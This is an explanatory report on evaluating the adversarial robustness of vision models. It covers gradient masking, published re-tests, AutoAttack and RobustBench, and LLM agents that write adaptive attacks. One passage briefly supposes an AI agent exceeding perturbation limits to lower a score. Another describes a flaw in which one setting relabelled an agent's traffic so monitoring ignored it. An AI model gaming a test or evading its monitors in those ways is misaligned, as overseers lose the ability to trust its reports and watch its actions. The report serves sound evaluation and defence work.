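A developer may run an attack for too few steps, leave it on its default settings, or overlook gradient masking. Other weaknesses in an attack are harder to spot. For example, the loss that guides the search can have several parts, and the gradient of one part may outweigh the others and send the search in a poor direction. Talluri cites an attack designed for this problem that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

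Defences with a random step need repeated attempts. Suppose an altered image fools such a model one time in five. A test that submits every image once gives a robust accuracy of about 80%. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times will get through at least once with probability

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

According to Talluri, single-attempt tests have inflated the scores of models that clean each image with a random process. Talluri proposes testing with at least 50 random draws.

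A smaller attack budget also raises the score. In the linear model with 3,072 pixel values, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 halves the attacker's largest possible shift from 0.96 to 0.48. If the correct class leads by 0.7, only the larger budget lets the attacker change the model's answer. Both budgets are conventional choices, so a buyer comparing two products has to check that they were tested with the same one. The tests also have to use the same kind of change, since a model trained to resist slight changes to every pixel may fail when someone rotates the picture.

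Easy images have a similar effect, as tests of deepfake detectors show. These models judge whether an image is genuine or has been made or altered with AI. Many researchers train and test them on clean laboratory collections. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead tested them on 232 images from political incidents on social media, most of them small and heavily compressed. The best detector from a university or government body reached an AUC of 74.78%. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random genuine image, so guessing gives 50%. Commercial detectors generally did better but also struggled.

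Independent testers can choose images that lower scores. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors, five of them commercial, on 100 images hand-picked for their difficulty. A detector's score on such a set may be well below what an ordinary customer would see.

The same test shows how much the metric matters. Of the 100 images, 79 were fake, so a program that always answers "fake" would be right 79% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the answers match the truth and gives that program a score of zero. They also found that some detectors with a high AUC made poor decisions at their default threshold, the score above which a detector calls an image fake, so a seller could truthfully advertise a high AUC for a product that works badly as shipped.

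Some testers save time by using stored adversarial images made with other models. *RAID* is a dataset of such images for testing detectors of AI-generated images. Stored images can be used even when the seller keeps the model secret, but this is a transfer attack, so a model usually scores higher on them than on adversarial images computed specifically for it.

A developer may also train a model on the same attacks that the test uses. Adversarial training is a sound defence, and developers ought to train on the attacks they expect, but the score then measures robustness only to the kinds of attack used in training. Developers can get a fairer estimate by keeping some kinds of attack out of training and using them only in the test.

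### Four attacks on one model

Developers can run strong attacks and still raise the score by how they combine the results. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of 1,000 unaltered images, and four attacks, run separately, reduce its accuracy to 70%, 68%, 72% and 65%. Because the attacks break different images, the model correctly classifies only 58% of images under both of the first two attacks, and only 40% under all four.

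| What the developer reports | Share of all images | Share of images first right |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest attack | 72% | 80% |
| The first attack | 70% | 78% |
| The average of the four attacks | 69% | 76% |
| The strongest single attack | 65% | 72% |
| Images that survive the first two attacks | 58% | 64% |
| Images that survive all four attacks | 40% | 44% |

Every figure in the table is correct, and the highest is twice the lowest. A developer who runs only two attacks and combines the results properly would report 58% in good faith. A fifth attack might lower the 40% figure further.

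A buyer who sees only the four separate accuracies cannot work out how many images survive all the attacks. The attacks broke 200, 220, 180 and 250 of the 900 images. If no image failed twice, they broke a total of 850 and 50 survive. If the strongest attack broke every image that the other three broke, 650 survive. The combined accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 65%. The buyer needs the results for each image, or at least the combined accuracy.

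The right robustness figure depends on the threat model. An attacker with a copy of the model can try all four attacks in private on each image and use whichever works, which leaves 40%. An attacker who has to use one method for every image would do best with the strongest, which leaves 65%. The average describes an attacker who picks a method at random, which few would do.

Real models show a similar gap. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several kinds of limit on how an attacker could change the images, and found that worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below average robustness. He worked alone and used his own tool, so the exact figure needs confirmation. He also cites an earlier study of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which the models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. That result depends partly on the range of strengths tested,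 since a large enough change can defeat any model.

### Outsiders have faults of their own

Developers are well placed to follow NIST's advice and try to break their own defences, because they have full access and can run millions of queries without anyone blocking their account. An outsider attacking a face-check app through a phone screen may not know how the app crops a photograph before passing it to the model.

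Inside knowledge can help testers find flaws, as a test of a different kind of system shows. In March 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR sent one person to the AI company Anthropic for three weeks to attack the software that monitors the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw METR found, in which changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and caused the monitoring software to ignore it. METR said some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

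Outside testers can also run attacks badly, for instance with faulty software, and some have a commercial interest in the result. Iterate.ai, a business-software company, ranked eleven AI systems in *IBIB* (2026), several of them from competitors. It disclosed the conflict and paid the whole computing bill of $245.99, but it didn't tell the sellers about the test or give them a chance to reply before publication. It also kept the test data private, so readers can't check the ranking. Disclosing a conflict helps readers judge a test, but someone with no stake in the result still needs to check it.

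### Access, payment and the right to publish

Developers decide who can access their models and in what form. Adan and colleagues cite research finding that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. They also point out that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that some have called for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

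In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend this arrangement and note that a developer's internal records can show that its tests used weak attacks, missed part of the system or otherwise overstated robustness. A buyer of a vision model could ask for similar records of every attack the developer tried, with its settings and result.

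Working inside a company does not guarantee enough access. When METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they spent six days there but could not query the model involved. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes accepting "insufficient evidence" as a result of an evaluation. This matters particularly for robustness because poor access tends to raise the score, so without such a rule the seller gains by refusing access.

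Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, because a stolen model helps both competitors and attackers. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from RUSI, a London defence and security institute, sets out the risks of different kinds of access. It draws on 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google sponsors the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, though that doesn't make the paper wrong.

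Payment can bias a test even if nobody asks for a particular result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares paid AI evaluators with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient.

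One remedy is a common fund for evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, start one. An evaluator's fee would then depend less on one company's approval, but the industry could still influence who gets the money. *Key Institutional Considerations* goes further and proposes that the law make companies pay, and that neither they nor the evaluators help to run the fund. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result. They would get no bonus for finding more failures either, so they would have less reason to exaggerate trivial weaknesses.

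Publication rights matter because a seller can choose which honest test results to publish. Suppose four independent laboratories each run a different one of the four attacks in the example, and the seller publishes only the 72% result. The published score is then 32 points higher than the share of images the model gets right under all four attacks. Developers can also choose when to be tested, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect it to go well.

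An evaluator might publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. If there is only a statement, readers may assume that the result was good. Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator in control of the text. The developer could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the conclusions. For a vision model, it might be fair for the evaluator to publish the score straight away but withhold the instructions for a working attack until the seller has fixed the flaw.

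### Few direct comparisons exist

Hardly anyone has published a comparison of a seller's adversarial score with an independent tester's score for the same commercial vision product. A fair comparison would need the same model version, images and attack budget, and sellers seldom publish enough detail for that. *RAID* (2025) includes a small, preliminary test of adversarial images on two commercial detectors, from Sightengine and Hive, but it compares the results with those on ordinary images, not with the sellers' own adversarial scores. The US government's case against IntelliVision, a seller of face recognition, was about whether the company had adequate evidence for its anti-spoofing claim, not about two competing scores.

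Comparisons of ordinary accuracy are easier to find, and their results are mixed. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) cites an original accuracy claim of 89.2% for Community Forensics, an AI-image detector. A later independent test gave 75% in one place and 78% in another. The same paper cites outside tests of Hive's commercial detector, which was 98.03% accurate on 630 artworks and 100% accurate on 200 images. A broader outside test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, found accuracies well below sellers' marketing claims, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. But a lower score on different images does not prove that the original test was biased, since the second set may be harder. None of these figures measures how a detector performs against an attacker trying to defeat it.

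NIST has begun building a neutral testing service that could fill part of the gap. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unreleased data and publishes the scores under each model's name. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. Its first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and the plan does not mention adversarial attacks.

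For now, the best evidence comes from academic defences, because their developers often publish the code and parameters outsiders need to repeat the original test and then try stronger attacks.

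## Image-classifier defences re-tested by outside researchers

A defence is anything a developer adds to a model or its training to help it withstand adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, usually reporting a robust accuracy they measured themselves. In 2018 and 2020, other researchers repeated the original tests on groups of published defences, then tried stronger attacks. Nearly all the scores fell, many to almost zero. The most common fault in 2018 was gradient masking, in which adversarial examples existed but the model's gradients didn't lead the original attacks to them.

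### How a defence can hide the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees the image. A value of 100 becomes 96. The gradient measures how the loss would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. But 100.01 also becomes 96, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero, as it is for nearly every other pixel value. Projected gradient descent moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so the image is unchanged even after 1,000 steps, and the tester records a failed attack.

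Adversarial examples still exist after the defence rounds pixel values. A value of 100 rounds to 96, but if the tester raises it to 105, it rounds to 112, so a change of 5 levels grows to 16 by the time it reaches the classifier. The tester only needs another way to find which pixels to raise.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe one in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The tester runs the image through the whole defended model, including the rounding, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. If $g$ is the rounding step, $f$ the classifier and $\hat{x}$ the current image, then

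$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually points in a useful direction because the rounded image looks much like the original. If a defence changes the image too much for this shortcut, the tester can substitute a smooth function that behaves like the real step. The tester should use the substitute only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the model's predictions, their attacks became much weaker or failed.

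Defences can also hide the gradient with randomness. If a model resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient for one size may be useless for the next, so the tester averages the gradients from many random draws. Long chains of calculation can shrink the gradient. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.9, only about 0.003% is left at the end. The tester can sometimes avoid the chain by searching over other variables, such as the inputs to an image generator.

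A tester can also use a black-box attack, which doesn't need the model's gradients. In the rounding example, comparing the model's scores at pixel values of 92 and 108 shows a difference, because 92 rounds to 96 and 108 rounds to 112.

Many developers mask gradients by accident, though some do it on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence that in effect took the logarithm of an exponential. The two operations cancel out mathematically, but computing them made the gradients unstable. Removing this calculation was a large part of how the researchers broke the defence.

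### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- A single large step fools the model more often than many small steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random changes fool the model where a gradient-based attack does not.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.

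None of these should happen if the attack works properly. A white-box attacker, for example, can always ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack.

Developers sometimes published signs of gradient masking without recognising them. Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made with another model. Another defence still scored nearly 40% when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range, enough to turn any picture grey. Its developers took the fall in accuracy as larger changes were allowed as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy should have reached zero.

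Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as sufficient evidence that a defence doesn't mask its gradients, although some defences that add random noise do mask them without showing the usual signs.

### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues selected every defence at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The nine defences included a detection method that its developers said they had not intended as a defence. Selecting every such defence made the sample unusually fair, because the testers could not pick only those that looked weak.

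Seven of the nine defences masked their gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had considered an attack that covered many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradients over random choices was enough to reduce the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to zero.

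The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues scored 47% in the re-test, about the same as the 45.8% they had reported themselves. So an outside test doesn't always produce a lower score, even when the testers are experts with full access.

Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from three leading conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition. They wanted a variety of ideas, so when they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported results for every defence they selected, and all 13 failed. These results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for defences in general, because the selection was not random.

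The table gives examples from both re-tests, all on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was about 2.5/255.

| Defence | What it does | Developers' score | Score after re-test | Year of re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns pixel values into ones and zeros | 80% | 30% | 2018 |
| PixelDefend | Uses an image generator to clean the picture | 46% | 9% | 2018 |
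| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% | 2020 |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% | 2020 |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several models to differ from one another | 48% | 0% | 2020 |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with other images | about 57% | 44% | 2020 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one detector for each class | 55% | 37% | 2020 |

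At the time of the 2017 re-test, almost no developers had tested their defences with an adaptive attack. By the 2020 re-test nearly all had, but many had reused an attack that broke an older defence without changing it to fit their own.

Re-testing the ensemble diversity defence took little extra work. Its developers had run their main attacks for only ten steps. Using the developers' code, Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Attacking each image three times reduced accuracy to 7%. They then ran a different type of attack on the images the model still classified correctly, which reduced accuracy to 5%, and to zero after a few repeats.

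When a defended model keeps some accuracy under attack, the defence isn't always the reason. A model using mixup inference kept 44% accuracy, but the same model scored 42.5% without it. Some defences made models less robust. ME-Net, which deletes many of an image's pixels at random and fills them in again, scored 32% when combined with adversarial training, while the same type of network scored over 40% with adversarial training alone. This is probably because the developers had trained the model on a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

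The researchers contacted the developers of all 13 defences before submitting their paper, and all but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which researchers have kept proposing defences that adaptive attacks then break. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing have held up, but adversarial training becomes hard to apply to large models, and the certificates from randomised smoothing typically cover only changes too small for people to notice.

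### Testing the attack before trusting the score

Until 2022, researchers mainly showed that a developer's test was too weak by breaking the defence, which takes a lot of skilled work. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a check that takes less work. They plant an adversarial example in a copy of the model and see whether the developer's attack finds it.

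The tester starts with one image and makes many slightly altered copies, well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one copy that uses the full budget. The tester then replaces only the network's last layer, training the new one to put the original and the slightly altered copies in one class and the full-budget copy in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the full-budget copy is an adversarial example by construction. The tester runs the developer's attack on this modified model and repeats the process for many images. If the attack often fails to find an adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

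To check that the planted examples are not too easy to find, the tester also tries random changes, using about as many attempts as the attack does. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack is effective.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. For 11 of them, the original attacks failed the test, scoring below 95%. This result measures how well the test catches bad evaluations, not how common they are, because other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences.

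The other two had not been broken before. For one of them, the developers' attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a programming mistake let some of the model's internal settings change during the attack. After the researchers froze the settings and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was supposed to detect adversarial examples, but its developers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. A new attack that also tried to avoid detection cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

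Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers tried to move the model away from its own answer instead of the correct one, so their attack corrected the mistake on some images the model had got wrong. The test can't detect this, because the modified model always starts with the right answer. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

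Some attacks that failed the test had still broken the defence they targeted. The test is therefore most useful as a reason to distrust a high score. A buyer could ask a seller to run the test and report the result, so the seller would not have to hand over the model.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published a defence called *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to them, and takes predictions from several layers of the network. It combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents one overconfident layer from determining the answer.

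The defence looked promising because it resisted AutoAttack without adversarial training. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a plain grey image until the model classified it as a particular class, the result also contained features that people could recognise, as it would with a robust model. Attacks on ordinary models usually produce what looks like noise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its developers' public code and reproduced the scores posted with it. The original paper reported higher scores for larger models that were not public. The researchers also ran the developers' attack through the planted-example test, which it passed only 60% of the time. They then strengthened the attack in stages, measuring accuracy on 100 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100, a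 similar collection with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that uses a simple average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further small improvements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
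| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax while computing the attack gave the biggest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 and the second biggest on CIFAR-100, which shows that CrossMax had been masking the gradients. With only 100 images, each figure could be off by several points, but that can't explain a fall of 50 points on CIFAR-10.

However, the researchers' first version, from November 2024, wrongly reported robust accuracy near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explains that he tried to reproduce this result, got inconsistent numbers and found a bug in the researchers' code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which kept its changes within 8/255 but measured them from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change could therefore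 reach 160/255, and one attacked image had changed by 83/255, which is clearly visible.

The researchers admitted the mistake within days, corrected the paper and thanked Fort in it. They also changed the attack so that it saves its final images to a file, and a separate program now checks those images against the original pictures and the original defence. Any outside tester could do the same with little effort.

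Fort still disagreed about how robust the defence was. He tested a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with the budget properly enforced. This doesn't contradict the corrected 13.6%, because the models were different. Both figures are much lower than the developers' score of 48%, although the outsiders' first score was too low.

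Fort also raised a more basic objection, that it is debatable whether a model has made a mistake if the attack changes what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images that had fooled the model and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most gave the same wrong answers as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. But two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful attacks produced changes people could interpret. The objection would be stronger if the result held with hundreds of images and a free choice of answers.

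### Defences that clean images with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Some developers use one to filter incoming images. They add noise to mask any adversarial change, have the diffusion model remove the noise, and pass the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The best-known defence of this kind is DiffPure.

Defences such as DiffPure are hard to test because they combine randomness with a long chain of calculations. Computing the full gradient through dozens of cleaning steps takes a lot of memory, so early testers used approximations. *ADBM* (2024), which introduced a rival defence, found the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. It saved memory by recalculating intermediate results, which let it compute the full gradient and average it over many random draws.

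The shortcut from the rounding example, computing the gradient as if the filter did nothing, works poorly on diffusion defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several kinds of filter and found that blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image almost unchanged, so the shortcut works on them. Diffusion models change even a clean image considerably, so the shortcut gives a poor gradient. A tester who relied on this well-known method would overstate the robustness of a diffusion defence.

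According to Talluri, a later study by Kassis and colleagues found that previous testers had also computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the defence failed, even when the model cleaned each image several times and took a majority vote. A separate group confirmed the findings. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the apparent robustness to the attacker not knowing the model's random choices, and therefore not knowing how to alter the image. When the attacker in its experiments knew those choices in advance, the diffusion model could not remove the adversarial changes.

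Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes broad, smooth changes to an image. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the scores of two diffusion defences to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result shows a real weakness, but it can't be compared directly with the defences' original scores because the attack exceeds the usual limit on changes to each pixel. *TARO* also presents a new diffusion defence that scored substantially better against the same attack. That score again comes from the defence's developers, and outside researchers will need to test it.

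### AI agents as outside testers

Automating adaptive attacks could let outsiders re-test far more models. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) showed that software could do part of the tuning these attacks need, although Tramèr and colleagues had ruled out automation in 2020. The paper's program assembled attacks from known components and tried them on 24 defences. It found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack for ten of them and did about as well or better on the other 14.

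AI agents based on language models can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of how well they do this. The researchers narrowed about 612,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. The final benchmark has 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 exercises from an online course with similar defences in much cleaner code.

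The benchmark gives an agent each defence's code, its perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and the agent must return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. In the first version, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, while one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises.

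The agents often failed before they reached the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a full attack on 11. When a gradient existed but was masked, the agent never worked out how to fix it. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have.

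All these scores come from models available by mid-2025. AI agents have improved a great deal since, so 37% is probably well below what the best ones could do in late 2026. *Claudini* (2026) is further evidence of this, since its agents, working without human help, invented attacks on language models that beat more than 30 published methods. These agents also weaken the conclusion from 2020, because they write and adjust a new attack for each target, so people may no longer have to do the tuning that is still necessary.

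In early 2025, attacking a defence already cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. At the higher price, attacking all 75 defences would cost about $280. An outside tester could therefore repeat the attack every time a developer updates a model. Developers could do the same before publishing a score, and would have little excuse for running a weak attack. Criminals have access to the same tools, which is another reason to keep optimised attacks in a test plan.

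When attacks are easy to run, their results must also be easy to check. A program can easily confirm that an attack worked by measuring the model's accuracy on the altered images and comparing those images with the originals. The comparison should always be included, because an agent trying to lower a score could exceed the limit on how much an image may be changed, as Zhang and colleagues did. A failed attack is harder to interpret. If an agent spends its time trying to get old software to work and then gives up, its failure is not evidence that the model is robust. Testers could run the planted-example test on the agent's attack and report a failure only if the attack passes.

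Carlini and colleagues also warn that not every successful attack is conclusive, because some implementations in the benchmark were simplified or had poorly chosen settings. An agent might break one of these even if the developers' best version would withstand the attack.

### How far academic authors stand in for sellers

Academic developers, like sellers, choose their own attacks and benefit from a high score. A company's engineers could also easily make the mistakes in these cases, such as running an attack for too few steps, using a faulty gradient or ignoring half the defence. But there are reasons to expect commercial scores to be inflated by a different amount.

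Conferences reward new ideas, so researchers have more reason than companies to invent new kinds of defence, and old attacks are most likely to fail against these. If a company uses ordinary adversarial training, the 2018 re-test suggests that its score may be about right. But a company can still mask gradients by accident. Many products compress, resize or round images before classifying them, and some combine several models. Developers add these steps for speed or accuracy, but each can make an attack fail without making the model more robust.

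Commercial defences are also less open. For all 13 defences in the 2020 re-test, the developers had published their code or supplied it on request. Sellers rarely do either, so an inflated commercial score is less likely to be discovered. AI agents don't remove this obstacle, because they make an attack less work only for someone who has the code and parameters. For a commercial product, that usually means the seller, a buyer with a contractual right to test, or someone who has stolen them.

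The academic record also exaggerates how often scores are wrong. Carlini and colleagues count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, but their search found 1,652 papers that might concern defences. Nobody has seriously attacked most of these, and researchers who fail to break a defence seldom publish the result. The best estimate of a failure rate comes from the 2018 re-test, because it covered every eligible defence at one conference. Seven of those nine defences did much worse than their developers had reported or implied. The sample is small, and the defences were experimental methods from eight years ago. The result gives a buyer good reason to ask which attacks a seller ran, but not to assume that the seller's score is wrong by the same amount.

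## The RobustBench leaderboard and its fixed set of attacks

RobustBench is the most widely used leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Its fixed set of attacks is AutoAttack, a package published in 2020 by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who later helped build RobustBench. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so a tester can't accidentally weaken it with poor settings.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

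Projected gradient descent needs a step size, and a bad choice can make the attack fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a version that sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget, enough to cross the whole allowed range at once, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the most damaging image found so far.

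AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two losses. Cross-entropy, the usual one, stops working when a model is extremely confident. Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 10, 8 and 5, which makes the probability of the first class about 88%. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the model's answers don't change. But the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so the gradient no longer gives Auto-PGD a direction in which to change the image.

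Croce and Hein's second loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids this problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example the loss is −2/5, or −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change it. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

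The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, instead of the most damaging change within the budget. It uses gradients but can still work on some models that mask them. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake, and stops after 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of four CIFAR-10 models with a budget of about 8/255.

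| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

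On the model with ordinary adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks gave scores within half a point of each other, so any of them would have given nearly the right score. On the other models, a tester who picked the wrong attack would have greatly overestimated robustness. Cross-entropy hardly lowered the accuracy of the level-sets model, and FAB failed on every image for k-Winners-Take-All.

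### What AutoAttack did to published scores

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers at recent leading conferences. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 scored lower than their developers had reported. Thirteen scores fell by more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those by more than 30. One model's score dropped from 66.9% to 26.93%. The one model that didn't score lower came out 0.03 points higher, because its developers had run an attack with 180 restarts that required far more computation. AutoAttack also gave lower scores in all nine tests of models with a random component, with drops of more than 10 points in seven.

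About half of the 49 scores fell by roughly four points or less. These small falls are weak evidence of bias, because most developers had relied on projected gradient descent or something weaker, and a combination of four attacks should lower a score somewhat even if the original test was competent. The large falls are harder to excuse, since Croce and Hein used about as much computing time as the developers had on average and did not adapt their attacks to individual defences.

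The study was much larger than the re-tests of 2018 and 2020, but it did not cover every eligible model. Croce and Hein needed a model's parameters, or at least the code to retrain it, and several developers did not reply or could not supply either. If developers with weak defences were less willing to share their models, the study understates the problem.

### How RobustBench works

Earlier attempts at a shared benchmark had problems. RobustML collected developers' claims alongside outsiders' attacks on them, but it ran no attacks itself and too few outsiders sent results. DEEPSEC tested many combinations of attack and defence. Nicholas Carlini criticised it for averaging results across attacks instead of reporting the worst case, and for allowing attacks to change the images too much.

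RobustBench combines a fixed test, AutoAttack, with outside attacks. Croce and colleagues write that the organisers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the developer's own result. A developer must publish a paper about the defence and share the model's parameters with the organisers, but need not make them public. If a developer has run AutoAttack but not shared the parameters, the organisers may temporarily list the result, marked as unverified.

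A model must also have a gradient that is not zero almost everywhere, always give the same answer to the same image, and classify images without solving an optimisation problem each time. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust, and nobody has found a fixed test that works for all of them. The rules also exclude some sound methods, including randomised smoothing, so a model's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it. A commercial product that rounds pixel values before classifying an image would also be excluded.

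RobustBench uses the usual per-pixel limits and applies the CIFAR-10 limit to CIFAR-100 as well. A second CIFAR-10 category limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5. Separate leaderboards for common kinds of image damage report average accuracy, because no attacker is choosing the damage.

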